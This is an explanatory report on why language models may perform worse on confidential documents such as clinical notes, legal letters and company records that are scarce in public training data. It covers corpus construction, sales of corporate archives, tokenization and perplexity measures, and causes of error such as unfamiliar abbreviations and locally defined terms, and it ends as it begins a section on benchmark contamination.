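# How language models perform on confidential documents missing from public training data

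## Which documents are missing from training data, and why

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It does most of this learning in a first stage, called pretraining, on a body of text called the pretraining corpus. Current models' corpora contain trillions of tokens, the great majority of which come from the public web.

Much of the world's writing never reaches the public web. Nurses and doctors write notes on patients, lawyers write to clients about the weak points of a case, and companies produce emails, chat messages, support tickets and board papers. Each of these is a confidential genre, meaning a type of document that the people who write and hold it normally keep from the public. A genre can be confidential even if some copies are public. Workplace email, for example, remains a confidential genre when a court publishes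 some emails, because nearly all of it stays private.

Hospitals, law firms and companies now use language models on confidential documents. People often confuse the question of whether models do worse on these documents than on comparable public ones with the question of whether the documents' absence from the training data explains any gap. A model could do badly on a hospital discharge summary because it has seen very few, or because discharge summaries are long, badly formatted and full of contradictions. Both questions depend on how much of this writing the training data lacks.

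### From the web to a corpus

Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, a foundation whose software follows links across the web and saves a copy of each page it reaches. These copies contain web code, menus and adverts as well as prose, so corpus builders process them in stages. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages for HPLT v2, a collection in 193 languages. Its builders took pages from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, extracted the readable text, sorted it by language, and removed near-duplicates by comparing short numerical fingerprints of the pages.

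Next, simple rules filter out pages with odd surface statistics, such as an unusual average word length or a lot of repetition. Many builders then apply a quality filter, a small model that scores every page, and keep the top scorers. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) compares two of these filters: FineWeb-Edu, which scores pages for educational value, and DCLM-fasttext, which looks for text that resembles a reference collection, mostly conversations with GPT-4. A ward handover note would presumably score badly on both. Even before quality filtering, rules and deduplication cut the data in the paper's experiments from 1.6 trillion tokens to 200 billion.

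Developers of the leading commercial models do not publish detailed accounts of how they build their training data. Most of what is known about the contents of web corpora therefore comes from open research collections. It is reasonable to assume that commercial collections start from much the same web pages.

### Genre and topic

A web page about asthma and a nurse's note on an asthma patient have little in common besides their topic. The web page is written for strangers, in full sentences and with its terms defined. The nurse writes for colleagues who know the patient, and leaves out whatever they can fill in. The note might read "SOB overnight, 2 puffs salbutamol, sats 94% RA, obs 4-hrly", meaning that the patient was short of breath overnight, took two puffs from an inhaler, had an oxygen saturation of 94% on room air and needs checking every four hours.

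Linguists call this a difference of register. Myntti and colleagues define registers as varieties of text, such as news, reviews and song lyrics, that belong to particular situations, and note that researchers in language technology more often say "genre". Wettig and colleagues use "format" for a page's style, intent and venue, which they distinguish from its topic, or subject matter.

They also measured how far the two overlap. Their measure is normalised mutual information,

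$$\mathrm{NMI}(T;F) = \frac{2\,I(T;F)}{H(T)+H(F)},$$

where $I(T;F)$ is the information that topic and format share, and $H(T)$ and $H(F)$ express how varied each is on its own. The value is 0 if knowing a page's topic gives no help in guessing its format, and 1 if each fixes the other completely. On 200 billion tokens of web text it came to about 0.10. Some pairs do go together, such as documentation and software development, but for most of the web the two are close to independent.

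Wettig and colleagues also turned each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts near one another, and used an algorithm to sort the pages into 24 clusters. The clusters matched topics fairly well (0.46 on the same scale) but formats poorly (0.13), and using 576 clusters barely changed this. An engineer who uses this kind of similarity to check a corpus for medical text will find plenty of health pages, and could easily conclude that the corpus covers medicine well even if it contains no clinical notes.

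The genre of a model's training text affects its performance. Myntti and colleagues trained small models, each with 1.71 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens from a single register and gave them nine standard tests. A model trained on the natural mixture of registers beat all of them. Among the single registers, instructions and descriptions gave the best results, opinion pieces did surprisingly well and news did surprisingly badly. The model trained only on how-to pages was good at questions about physical objects but scarcely better than guessing on world knowledge. The model trained on narratives did well on social situations but struggled with science.

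Wettig and colleagues got a compatible result with a different method, keeping the whole web in the training mixture but changing the proportions. They trained models with 1 billion parameters and averaged their scores on nine tests. Adjusting topics raised the average from 51.6% to 53.7%, adjusting formats raised it to 53.4%, and adjusting both raised it to 54.6%. The further gain from adjusting both suggests that format and topic are at least partly distinct.

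Neither experiment included confidential documents in its training text or tests, and the models were tiny by current standards. Myntti and colleagues point out that their model trained on song lyrics and poems was bound to score poorly because none of the nine tests measures anything poetic. Standard public tests don't cover clinical notes or internal memos either, so a developer who follows only those tests would have no sign that such documents were missing from the training data.

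### What the web contains

The most detailed public inventory of formats is WebOrganizer, Wettig and colleagues' system for labeling web pages. They drafted categories from existing web directories, had a large model (Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct) sort sample pages into them, and revised the categories where the model's labels were uncertain. They then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the large model's labels and used it to label the 200-billion-token corpus.

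The final list has 24 formats: organisations' "about" pages, personal "about" pages, academic writing, audio transcripts, comment sections, content listings, creative writing, documentation, FAQs, knowledge articles, legal notices, listicles, organisational news, news articles, nonfiction writing, personal blogs, product pages, question-and-answer forums, spam and advertising, structured data, customer support, truncated pages, tutorials and user reviews.

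None of these categories covers patient records, private letters or internal memos, though several have names that suggest private documents. "Legal notices" means terms of service, disclaimers, privacy policies and licence agreements, which lawyers write for anyone to read. "Customer support" means troubleshooting guides for the general public, not the tickets in which a company's staff discuss a fault. Audio transcripts include court hearings, but most hearings are public.

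HPLT v2 provides a second breakdown, using a scheme that linguists designed for the unrestricted web. The scheme has nine main registers, and Myntti and colleagues list roughly how much English text carries each label.

| Main register | Typical content | Tokens, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| Informational Description | Wikis, information sites | 695 |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 |
| Informational Persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 |
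| Opinion | Opinionated texts, sermons | 416 |
| Interactive Discussion | Discussion forums | 314 |
| Machine Translation | Machine-translated pages | 306 |
| How-to-Instructions | Recipes, instructions | 100 |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 |

The figures are good only for rough comparison, though their order of magnitude is informative. A page can have several labels or none, so the figures do not add up to the size of the corpus, and one subdivision of Informational Description has 781 billion tokens, more than the register it belongs to. Lyrics and poems, which people publish freely and in quantity, reach 20 billion tokens. A genre that people try hard to hide must be far below that, and neither scheme lists it separately.

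The genre may still be present in the data even though it has no row of its own. Wettig and colleagues wanted a short list in which every category had a reasonable presence, so they merged the rare ones into others. Cooking recipes, for instance, went into tutorials. Their labelling model had to assign one of the 24 formats to every page, with no "none of these" option. A leaked discharge summary would have been labelled as structured data or academic writing without anyone noticing. In HPLT v2, it might be among the pages with no label.

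The classifier would also be of little use for counting something so rare. On pages where the large model labeled the format with high confidence, the small model gave the same label 92% of the time on average and 80% in the worst category. If one token in every 100,000 came from clinical notes, a corpus of 200 billion tokens would contain 2 million tokens of them, enough for a few thousand short notes but too few to distinguish from the classifier's errors. To show that a genre is absent, someone would have to search the corpus for it, which outsiders can do only when the corpus is open.

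### Why confidential genres are missing

Health privacy law keeps most clinical text out of public training data. In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) forbids hospitals, insurers and their contractors from disclosing identifiable patient information without the patient's authorisation, except for listed purposes such as treatment and payment. European data protection law puts health data in a special category with stricter conditions. Both sets of rules apply to text that can identify someone, so a hospital may in principle release notes after de-identification, which means removing or replacing the details that point to a person. This is laborious in free text because a identifying detail, such as a daughter's name or an employer, can appear in any sentence, and the hospital bears the risk of each one it misses.

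Legal privilege lets a client refuse to hand over letters and other confidential communications with a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice. The client can lose that right by showing a letter to outsiders, and an opponent in a lawsuit may then be able to demand it. Lawyers also owe their clients a duty of confidentiality that covers more than privileged letters. De-identification helps less here than in medicine, because the facts of a dispute often identify the parties even without names.

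Company documents are confidential partly for a similar reason. The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so publishing it ends the protection. Most internal memos contain nothing a competitor would pay for, but someone would have to read them all to find the ones that do, and until recently a company had nothing to gain from doing so. This lack of motive probably explains as much of the gap in training data as the law does.

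Technical barriers keep documents out of training data independently of legal ones. A crawler has no account or password, so it cannot enter a hospital's record system or a company's mail server. When it reaches a login page, it saves only that page. WebOrganizer's "truncated" format includes such pages, along with pages that are cut off or behind a paywall. *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data*, by McLaughlin and Palazzolo, reports that Slack, a messaging service popular with businesses, has blocked other software firms from searching or storing messages even where its customers permit it.

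A confidential document that reaches the open web still has a fair chance of being removed when a training corpus is built. Builders often use pattern-matching rules to find email addresses, telephone numbers and similar details, then either mask them or discard the page. These rules most affect documents full of contact details, such as referral letters and long email threads. General cleaning rules may remove more. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, describe real clinical notes as full of autofilled text, templates and repeated passages, which is close to what repetition filters and deduplication are designed to delete. Myntti and colleagues chose the less thoroughly cleaned version of HPLT v2 because they suspected that cleaning affects some registers more than others.

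### How confidential text gets in anyway

Models have been trained on some documents like these, although people often say they have never seen any. For some genres, that claim is becoming less accurate every month.

Courts and regulators publish some documents that would otherwise stay private. Parties to lawsuits file letters and memos as exhibits, and investigators sometimes release whole archives. The best known is the emails of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Companies listed on American exchanges must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which puts them online. Training data from these sources is authentic, but it over-represents large companies, companies in trouble and documents involved in disputes.

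Clinical notes become available mainly through research datasets. The most important is MIMIC, a collection of de-identified records from the intensive-care units of a Boston hospital. Its third version, MIMIC-III, covers more than 40,000 patients. According to Turtel and colleagues, the collection includes admissions, diagnoses, medications, laboratory results and bedside measurements, as well as free-text nursing notes, doctors' progress notes, radiology readings and discharge summaries. Only researchers who have obtained credentials and accepted terms of use may access it, so a web crawler should never find the original. But thousands of researchers have worked with MIMIC, and copies and derived material may have spread further than the original records.

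It is not known whether the leading models have trained on MIMIC-III. Turtel and colleagues used it to test predictions such as whether a patient would need a ventilator later in the same hospital stay. They put 500 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5, to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and to a version of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained on 6,400 similar questions. Their main measure of ranking was AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing scores 50%. gpt-oss-120b scored 70% before their training and 80% after it. GPT-5 also scored 80%, without any special training from them. GPT-5 may simply be the more capable model, but it may also have trained on these notes. OpenAI does not disclose either model's pretraining data, and the researchers list as a limitation that both may have learned from MIMIC-III or from works derived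 from it.

Users also give chatbots confidential text, as when a junior lawyer pastes in a draft letter to shorten it or a doctor asks for a tidier referral. The terms of several consumer services allow the provider to train on conversations unless the user opts out, while contracts with businesses usually prohibit this. Outsiders cannot tell how much confidential writing providers collect this way, or how much remains after they filter it.

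AI companies have also begun to ask for such documents directly. In January 2026 WIRED reported, citing internal documents, that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real work from past or present jobs. According to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment*, the company wanted the actual files, including spreadsheets, presentations and code repositories, and ran the project with the training-data firm Handshake AI. Contractors had to supply the original request along with the finished work, and OpenAI gave them a tool for removing proprietary or private details.

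The accounts differ on what the files were for. eWeek and Hills, in *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real Past Work Samples*, say that OpenAI wanted to measure its models against human workers. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* says the purpose was to "train and evaluate". A test is valid only if its files stay out of the training data, so if OpenAI wanted the files only for measurement, the project adds nothing to that data.

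Company archives, by contrast, are sold expressly for training. The trade began with failed startups. When the captioning company cielo24 closed, it sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails and project tickets for "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to a Forbes passage reproduced in beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*. SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, opened a marketplace for such archives in April 2026. Gizmodo reports that the material for sale includes source code, documents, workflows, Slack messages and emails, processed to remove personal information. Futurism's *Whale Fall* reports nearly 100 deals in a year and questions whether failed companies are the best source of training data about business.

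By October the marketplace had handled over 150 deals, and 47% of SimpleClosure's deals included code or data, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder received about $25,000 for code and expected about $15,000 more for the contents of the company's Slack, Notion, Figma and Google accounts. Surge AI, one of the buyers, uses such archives to build simulated workplaces where AI agents practise tasks. This training happens after pretraining, so a model can gain some experience of company records even though its pretraining corpus contained almost none.

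The largest sale on record, by far, is of internal data from Spirit Airlines, an American carrier that shut down in May 2026. Google won the bankruptcy auction in August with a bid of $10 million, beating the recruiting company Mercor's $7.5 million. The lot includes about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, but passenger profiles were never part of the sale. Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) also lists audits, financial databases, presentations and personnel information. Fortune (2026) reported that the flight attendants' union objected, arguing that employees' data is far more confidential than customers' data and gets far less protection.

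The union withdrew its objection on 9 November after Google agreed to leave out medical data, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary and safety records, and identity documents, and to let an independent assessor review the de-identified data. A judge approved the sale on 17 November, according to Smalley's *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (2026), so no model that Google released before that date can have been trained on the data. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said it was unclear whether anonymising could fully remove the privacy problem, according to a WIRED passage reproduced in EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails* (2026).

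Healthy companies are now getting offers for their data too. One firm told ITPro that it licenses the operational data of "leading companies" to AI developers, and that the Spirit sale applied the same process to a bankruptcy. According to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026), WIRED reviewed pitches in which brokers offered one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for a company's documents, emails, messages and tickets. In the same pitches, the brokers, who have a financial interest in these deals, claimed that AI developers' spending on private data was more than $45 billion.

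The law limits this trade unevenly. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, notes that in Europe a defunct company cannot sell data it never had the right to sell. The sales in these reports involve the email, chat, code and paperwork of ordinary businesses, and none include hospitals' patient notes or law firms' client files. It is not publicly known whether the purchases improve the models. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that no company has released tests comparing training on real company archives with the alternatives.

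### Degrees of absence

Since a plain "in" or "out" fits few of these cases, it helps to grade them.

| Degree | What the model has had to learn from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing of the genre and nothing much about it | A company's private codes and forms, used nowhere else |
| Present as imitation or description | Textbook samples, templates, fiction, articles about the genre | An invented case in a published medical paper |
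| Present in small amounts | Real documents, but few, or from few sources | Letters and emails filed as court exhibits |
| Present but undisclosed | Real documents, in a quantity only the developer knows | Company archives bought for training |

Few kinds of document are likely to be completely absent from training data, because people write about nearly everything they do. Much more often, the data contains imitations but not the real documents. For example, Turtel and colleagues' agreement for MIMIC-III bars them from printing real notes, so their paper illustrates the method with a made-up pneumonia patient, described in tidy, complete sentences. A crawler that picks up the paper therefore collects this tidy version. A model trained on many such samples may be able to describe accurately what a clinical note is for, without having been trained on the abbreviations, omissions and copied-forward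 errors of a real one.

Unlike the other three categories, "undisclosed" describes what outsiders know, and the true amount could be anything from zero to a great deal. Clinical notes are in this category as long as developers don't say whether they train on MIMIC, though it is safe to assume that the training data includes at least imitations. Lawyers' letters of advice are mostly present as imitations, with a few real ones from court files. Contracts are better represented than either because they appear in regulators' filings. Workplace email and chat were available only in small amounts for years, but the amount is undisclosed for any model trained since the archive sales began.

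## How unfamiliar documents lower a model's performance

An unfamiliar document can cause errors at several points between the text and the model's answer. For example, a clinician would read the invented hospital note "pt c/o SOB x3d, r/o PE" as "patient complains of shortness of breath for three days; rule out pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lung). If a doctor gives a language model this note and asks whether the patient has a clot, the right answer is that nobody knows yet, because "rule out" marks a diagnosis that someone still has to check.

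It helps to divide what happens next into four steps, although the model does not keep the later ones neatly apart.

1. A program called a tokenizer cuts the line into tokens. No text is lost, but an unusual abbreviation may end up as several fragments that mean little on their own.
2. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If its training data contained few lines like this one, the tokens that actually follow get low probabilities.
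3. The model interprets the line. "SOB" is also an insult, "PE" also stands for physical examination, and a model that takes "r/o" to mean "ruled out" has turned an open question into a negative finding.
4. The model writes its answer. It may have interpreted every abbreviation correctly and still answer badly, for instance by ignoring an instruction to reply only "yes", "no" or "not known".

Researchers can measure the first two steps on any text without asking the model a question, but they can observe the last two only in its answers.

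### Splitting text into tokens

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the builder starts with text split into single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Common words end up as one token, while rare words stay split into several.

The fragmentation ratio, which some papers call fertility, is the number of tokens in a text divided by the number of words. The invented line has six words, counting anything between spaces as a word. A tokenizer might cut it into 14 tokens (pt, c, /, o, S, OB, x, 3, d, a comma, r, /, o, PE), which gives a ratio of 2.3. The written-out version has 13 words and might need 15 tokens, a ratio of about 1.2. The shorthand takes the doctor much less typing, but it would reduce the token count by only one.

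Models tend to have more difficulty with text that the tokenizer splits into many pieces. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, found that within any one language, more fragmentation correlated with worse prediction. This doesn't show that fragmentation causes worse prediction, since rare words are both more fragmented and harder to predict.

Zheng and colleagues isolated the effect of token splits by changing how words were split while leaving the text the same. They gave three small models 20 standard tests with familiar words split at random into unfamiliar pieces. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. Even when the researchers split the text into single characters, the models kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, respectively. The models that performed better on normally split text also lost less. *Language Models are not Equally Robust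 to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that this tolerance varies widely between languages, models and tasks, so the result is most reliable for English.

Clinical shorthand is the opposite case, because the tokenizer splits it as it did in training but its words were rare in the training data. If odd splits alone lower a good model's performance so little, a high fragmentation ratio is better treated as a sign of rare words than as the cause of the errors. Changing the tokenizer may not help much either. In *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), two tokenizers averaged 1.43 and 1.41 tokens per word across 18 sets of French medical text.

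### Predicting the text

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens, with $p_i$ the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position $i$,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right).$$

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* uses this standard definition of perplexity. If a text has four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely options for each token. If one of the four probabilities falls to 0.01, the perplexity rises to about 5.3.

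One surprising token can more than double the perplexity of a short text, but a long document can have low perplexity even when its most important tokens are hard to predict. For example, a discharge summary full of template text has hundreds of easily predicted tokens, but the answer may depend on only a few others, such as an unusual drug or a local code.

Perplexity depends on how the tokenizer divides the text, so figures for models with different tokenizers are not strictly comparable. *BioMamba* reports perplexities for several medical models but offers them only as context. Bits per byte avoids most of the tokenizer problem by dividing the model's total loss in bits by the text's length in bytes. Text length also affects comparisons, since *Dreams are more “predictable” than you think* found that longer texts had lower perplexity. The same paper found that dream reports, though personal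 and unpolished, were on average easier to predict than Wikipedia articles when each text counted separately.

Low perplexity also does not guarantee good answers. In *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering*, Arias-Duart, Martin-Torres and colleagues (2025) compared up to 12 open models on medical tasks and found only a slight correlation between perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy. They add that training a model to follow instructions can greatly change its perplexity, which makes the measure harder to interpret for chatbots than for models that have only been pretrained.

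### Hospital notes against court cases

In *Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification*, Dai, Darkner and colleagues (2022) trained models to sort long documents into categories. Further training on the documents themselves helped much more with confidential discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, the research collection of intensive-care records, than with cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The researchers suspected that this was because court cases are on the public web and hospital notes are not. To investigate, they used both measures to test how RoBERTa, a 2019 model, handled each kind of text without any extra training.

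| | MIMIC-III notes | European human rights cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation ratio | 1.233 | 1.118 |
| Perplexity | 1.351 | 1.079 |

RoBERTa did worse on the hospital notes than on the court cases by both measures. Its perplexities are very low because it fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Filling the gap in "complains of ___ of breath" is much easier than continuing from "complains of". Taken at face value, the figures mean that RoBERTa typically gave the right token a probability of about 74% in the notes and 93% in the court cases. They can't be compared with the perplexities of models that predict from left to right.

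How the researchers prepared the text may also have affected the result. For their sorting experiments, they put the MIMIC-III notes into lower case, removed the punctuation and replaced digits with zeros, but did none of this to the court cases. They do not say which version of the notes they used for the comparison. If they used the cleaned version, the changes could have made the notes easier or harder to predict. Lower case turns "SOB" into the ordinary word "sob", and zeros are easier to predict than real numbers, but removing punctuation takes away some of the easiest tokens. The comparison is therefore consistent with the researchers' suspicion but is weak evidence for it.

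No one appears to have published the same comparison for a current model. Commercial providers generally don't reveal the probability of every token in text that users submit, so the newer measurements come from open models, most of which are no longer recent. *Evaluation of Language Models in the Medical Context Under Resource-Constrained Settings* (2024) measured perplexity on X-ray reports from a Boston hospital. The general-purpose LLaMA models did best, and the BioGPT models, which were trained on biomedical research papers, did worst. Size explains some of this difference, but the medium-sized BioGPT did not beat any general-purpose model in its size class. Evidently, training on a document's topic does not make up for a lack of training on its genre.

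*Does one size fit all?* measured perplexity on hospitals' internal reports of safety incidents, which are rarely public. GPT-2, a model from 2019, had an average perplexity of 142 to 375 depending on the type of incident, and MedAlpaca-7B, a larger medical model, had 64 to 180. The choice of test can matter even more than the choice of model, so a single perplexity for "clinical text" in general would mean very little. In *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs*, Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 14 on one test of clinical note-taking and 120 on another. The 70B version, which is almost nine times as large, had 11 and 94.

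### Four mechanisms

Neither measure shows why a model gets a particular answer wrong. There are at least four possible reasons, and they call for different repairs.

| Mechanism | Example in the invented line | What can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar wording | "c/o" and "x3d" | A stronger model, or a glossary |
| Unfamiliar layout and conventions | "PE" as a heading means physical examination | The whole document, or a tidier version of it |
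| Facts known only inside an organisation | "PE" is this hospital's name for its Park East ward | Only the organisation's own information |
| Habits that override instructions | The prompt defines "PE" as Park East, but the model answers about a clot | A stronger model |

#### Unfamiliar wording

Published medical writing is edited and fluent, while clinical notes contain slips such as "no evidence of evidence of fracture", an example from *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023).

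Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, compared clinical notes with pretraining data for individual abbreviations. They counted each abbreviation's uses in discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and estimated how many documents in Dolma, an open pretraining corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens, use it in the same sense.

| Abbreviation | Meaning | Uses in MIMIC-IV notes | Documents in Dolma (estimate) |
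|---|---|---|---|
| EOMI | Extraocular movements intact | 179,351 | 875 |
| AFIB | Atrial fibrillation | 82,950 | 111,475 |
| AVSS | Afebrile, vital signs stable | 10,766 | 12 |
| HKS | Heel-knee-shin test | 6,457 | 1 |
| GBM | Glioblastoma | 1,824 | 204,479 |

Disease names are common on the web because patients, journalists and researchers all write about them, but hardly anyone outside a hospital needs an abbreviation for normal eye movement. Across 100 abbreviations, how often each appeared in the notes was almost unrelated to how often it appeared in Dolma (rank correlation 0.15).

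In a separate set of abbreviations, models did better on those that appeared more often in their training corpora, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.72. But more capable models need fewer examples. Jia and colleagues asked models to explain the 100 abbreviations from the notes, each with very little context. Among four LLaMA models trained on the same corpus, accuracy rose from 54% for the smallest to 71% for the largest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024, scored 96% and was the only one to get AVSS right. Its undisclosed training data may include MIMIC notes, but it may also have guessed the meaning, since "vital signs stable" is a common phrase.

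Standard shorthand is the easiest of the four problems to fix, and models have improved a great deal since 2024. A glossary in the prompt can supply definitions that a weaker model doesn't know. A hospital can also train a model on its own notes. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that this makes later fine-tuning more efficient. When an abbreviation has several meanings, the model also needs context. "CA" can mean cancer or California, and a longer extract from the note will usually show which is meant.

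#### Unfamiliar layout and conventions

In a clinical note, the position of a phrase can change its meaning. "Breast cancer" under "Family history" is about a relative. Splitting the note into single sentences before giving it to a model removes that information. *CNSight* (2025), a comparison of tools that divide notes into sections, found that people also struggle with this. When shown difficult sentences with little context, they often chose "ambiguous" instead of a section. Among the tools, GPT-5 gave the most consistent gains. MedSpacy, a much simpler program, did well on free-flowing text but worse on structured sentences.

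Dai and colleagues found that a way of splitting documents that suits one genre can work less well for another. Their models could not process a long document whole, so they compared cutting it into equal segments with cutting it at paragraph breaks. They scored the results by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the model's labels are right) and recall (how many of the right labels it finds), which ranges from 0 to 1. For court cases, the two methods scored about the same, 0.812 with equal segments and 0.801 with paragraphs. For hospital notes, splitting at paragraphs lowered the score from 0.685 to 0.629, probably because the notes contain many very short paragraphs and each used up a whole segment, so less of the note fitted in. Current models can process a complete note, so they avoid this problem.

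Layout can also distort comparisons between models. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found that results varied most on four datasets of full notes with little cleanup. On these datasets, two medical models scored around 20 percentage points higher than their counterparts, while three others tended to score lower. The paper attributes part of this variation to differences in syntax, length and format between the datasets, many of which use only short snippets.

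Another remedy is to rewrite the document first. In *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models*, Hier, Carrithers and colleagues (2025) had a model rearrange 1,618 notes under standard headings and correct their wording. Experts who reviewed a random sample found no significant loss of data. However, the model has to interpret a note to rewrite it, and if it misread an abbreviation, the mistake would appear in fluent prose with no sign of doubt. Rewriting also cannot restore what the writer left out. Turtel and colleagues describe clinical notes as incomplete and shaped by how staff document their work. If a note does not mention a symptom, the patient may not have had it, or the nurse may not have asked. Someone who knows the ward's habits can often tell which, but it may not be clear from the text alone.

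#### Facts known only inside an organisation

A model can't work out from general knowledge that "PE" is the name of a ward at one hospital. It has the same problem with companies' project names, customer codes and database columns. In software from the German company SAP, for example, column names give little hint of what the columns contain.

In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested what happens when a document gives a familiar word a special meaning and the model does not see the definition. One of their examples is a distribution contract that defines "Trademarks" as only the names in an attached list. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks, and gives no sign that anything is missing. Asked whether this clause covers a similar name that is not on the list, a model answered wrongly without the definition and correctly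 with it.

To control the meanings exactly, they also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. These are the error rates when the models did not see the definitions:

| Type of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Words with their usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |
| Invented words | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common words with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |

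GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model, made about 70% fewer errors than DeepSeek on ordinary words, but only about 17% fewer on familiar words given a new meaning. These redefined words caused more errors than invented words, even though the invented words were the rarest. An engineer who searches for rare words to find likely errors would miss the worst cases. Measuring perplexity might not reveal them either, since the sentences can look ordinary.

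Asking the model again doesn't help much. DeepSeek V4 Flash first got 229 of 761 questions wrong. When Wu and Xiao asked each of those questions ten more times, it gave the same wrong answer all ten times on 93 of them, and a majority vote was still wrong on 142. On redefined words, the model's stated confidence separated wrong answers from right ones slightly worse than chance.

Giving DeepSeek the definition of each term raised its accuracy from 70% to 97%. Prompting a model to think about what a word probably means cannot supply a fact that exists only in the document. When the researchers instead asked DeepSeek to write its own explanation of each term beforehand, without the source, accuracy reached only 71%. These explanations corrected 86 errors but turned 79 right answers into wrong ones.

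In real contracts, the definition corrected only about half of the errors. Some of the remaining errors may reflect mistakes in the answer key, which a model drafted. When two other models checked a sample of 20 contract questions, both agreed with the key on only 13. Some questions may also have depended on facts in other clauses.

A longer prompt solves the problem if the definition is somewhere in the document. But many systems search the document and give the model only the passages that look relevant. In Wu and Xiao's tests on contracts, these passages included the needed definition only 29% to 44% of the time. The contracts come from a public collection, so this kind of error can occur even with documents that a model may have trained on. Someone at the hospital has to explain the name of a ward, because people there may never have written down what it means.

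#### Habits that override instructions

A model can also fail to use the right definition even when it is in the prompt. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) describes a 2021 question-answering experiment in which Longpre and colleagues replaced names in a passage and found that models sometimes still gave the answer they had memorised.

*When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same behaviour in logic problems. One prompt defined "AB", which normally means "A and B", as "A or B". ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both simplified the expression using the normal meaning, while Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the definition. In another problem, Claude rejected a non-standard definition of a common circuit component and used the textbook one. Claude and ChatGPT each got one of the seven questions of this type wrong, and Gemini got two wrong.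 With so few questions, the results show that the error occurs but not how often.

The best models almost always follow simple redefinitions. Wu and Xiao gave models 1,244 questions in which the prompt states a new meaning for a word. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63%. A new definition can also take effect only partly. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), telling a model that "letter" means "mouse" raised the probability of "letter" as the next word after "The cat chased the tiny gray" from 0% to 59% and lowered that of "mouse" from 18% to 2%.

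Some of these habits come from fine-tuning rather than public text. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tested instructions that go against what models learn in fine-tuning, such as giving advice without any lists or paragraph breaks. The best model at the time, o3, scored about 76%. Models that reason at length before answering did better. For example, the reasoning version of Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model scored 54%, while the ordinary version scored 40%. An organisation with an unusual house style could have this problem even if the model had trained on thousands of its documents.

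Adding documentation helps little when a model already fails to use what it has. In tests on SAP's databases, models made little use of the documentation. To find out whether a model lacks a fact or fails to use it, a tester can put the definition directly beside the question. If the answer is still wrong, the model may be defaulting to a pattern learned in training, or the answer may depend on other information that the model lacks.

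## How to tell whether missing training data causes a low score

The performance gap is a model's score on public material minus its score on comparable confidential material:

$$G = S_{\text{public}} - S_{\text{confidential}}$$

A model might answer 85% of questions correctly on published case reports but 65% on a hospital's own notes. Missing training data could cause this 20-percentage-point gap, but so could an inflated score on the published reports or a harder set of notes.

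### Inflated public scores

Public scores can be too high because of contamination, which means that a model's training data included test material. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a bug and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see.

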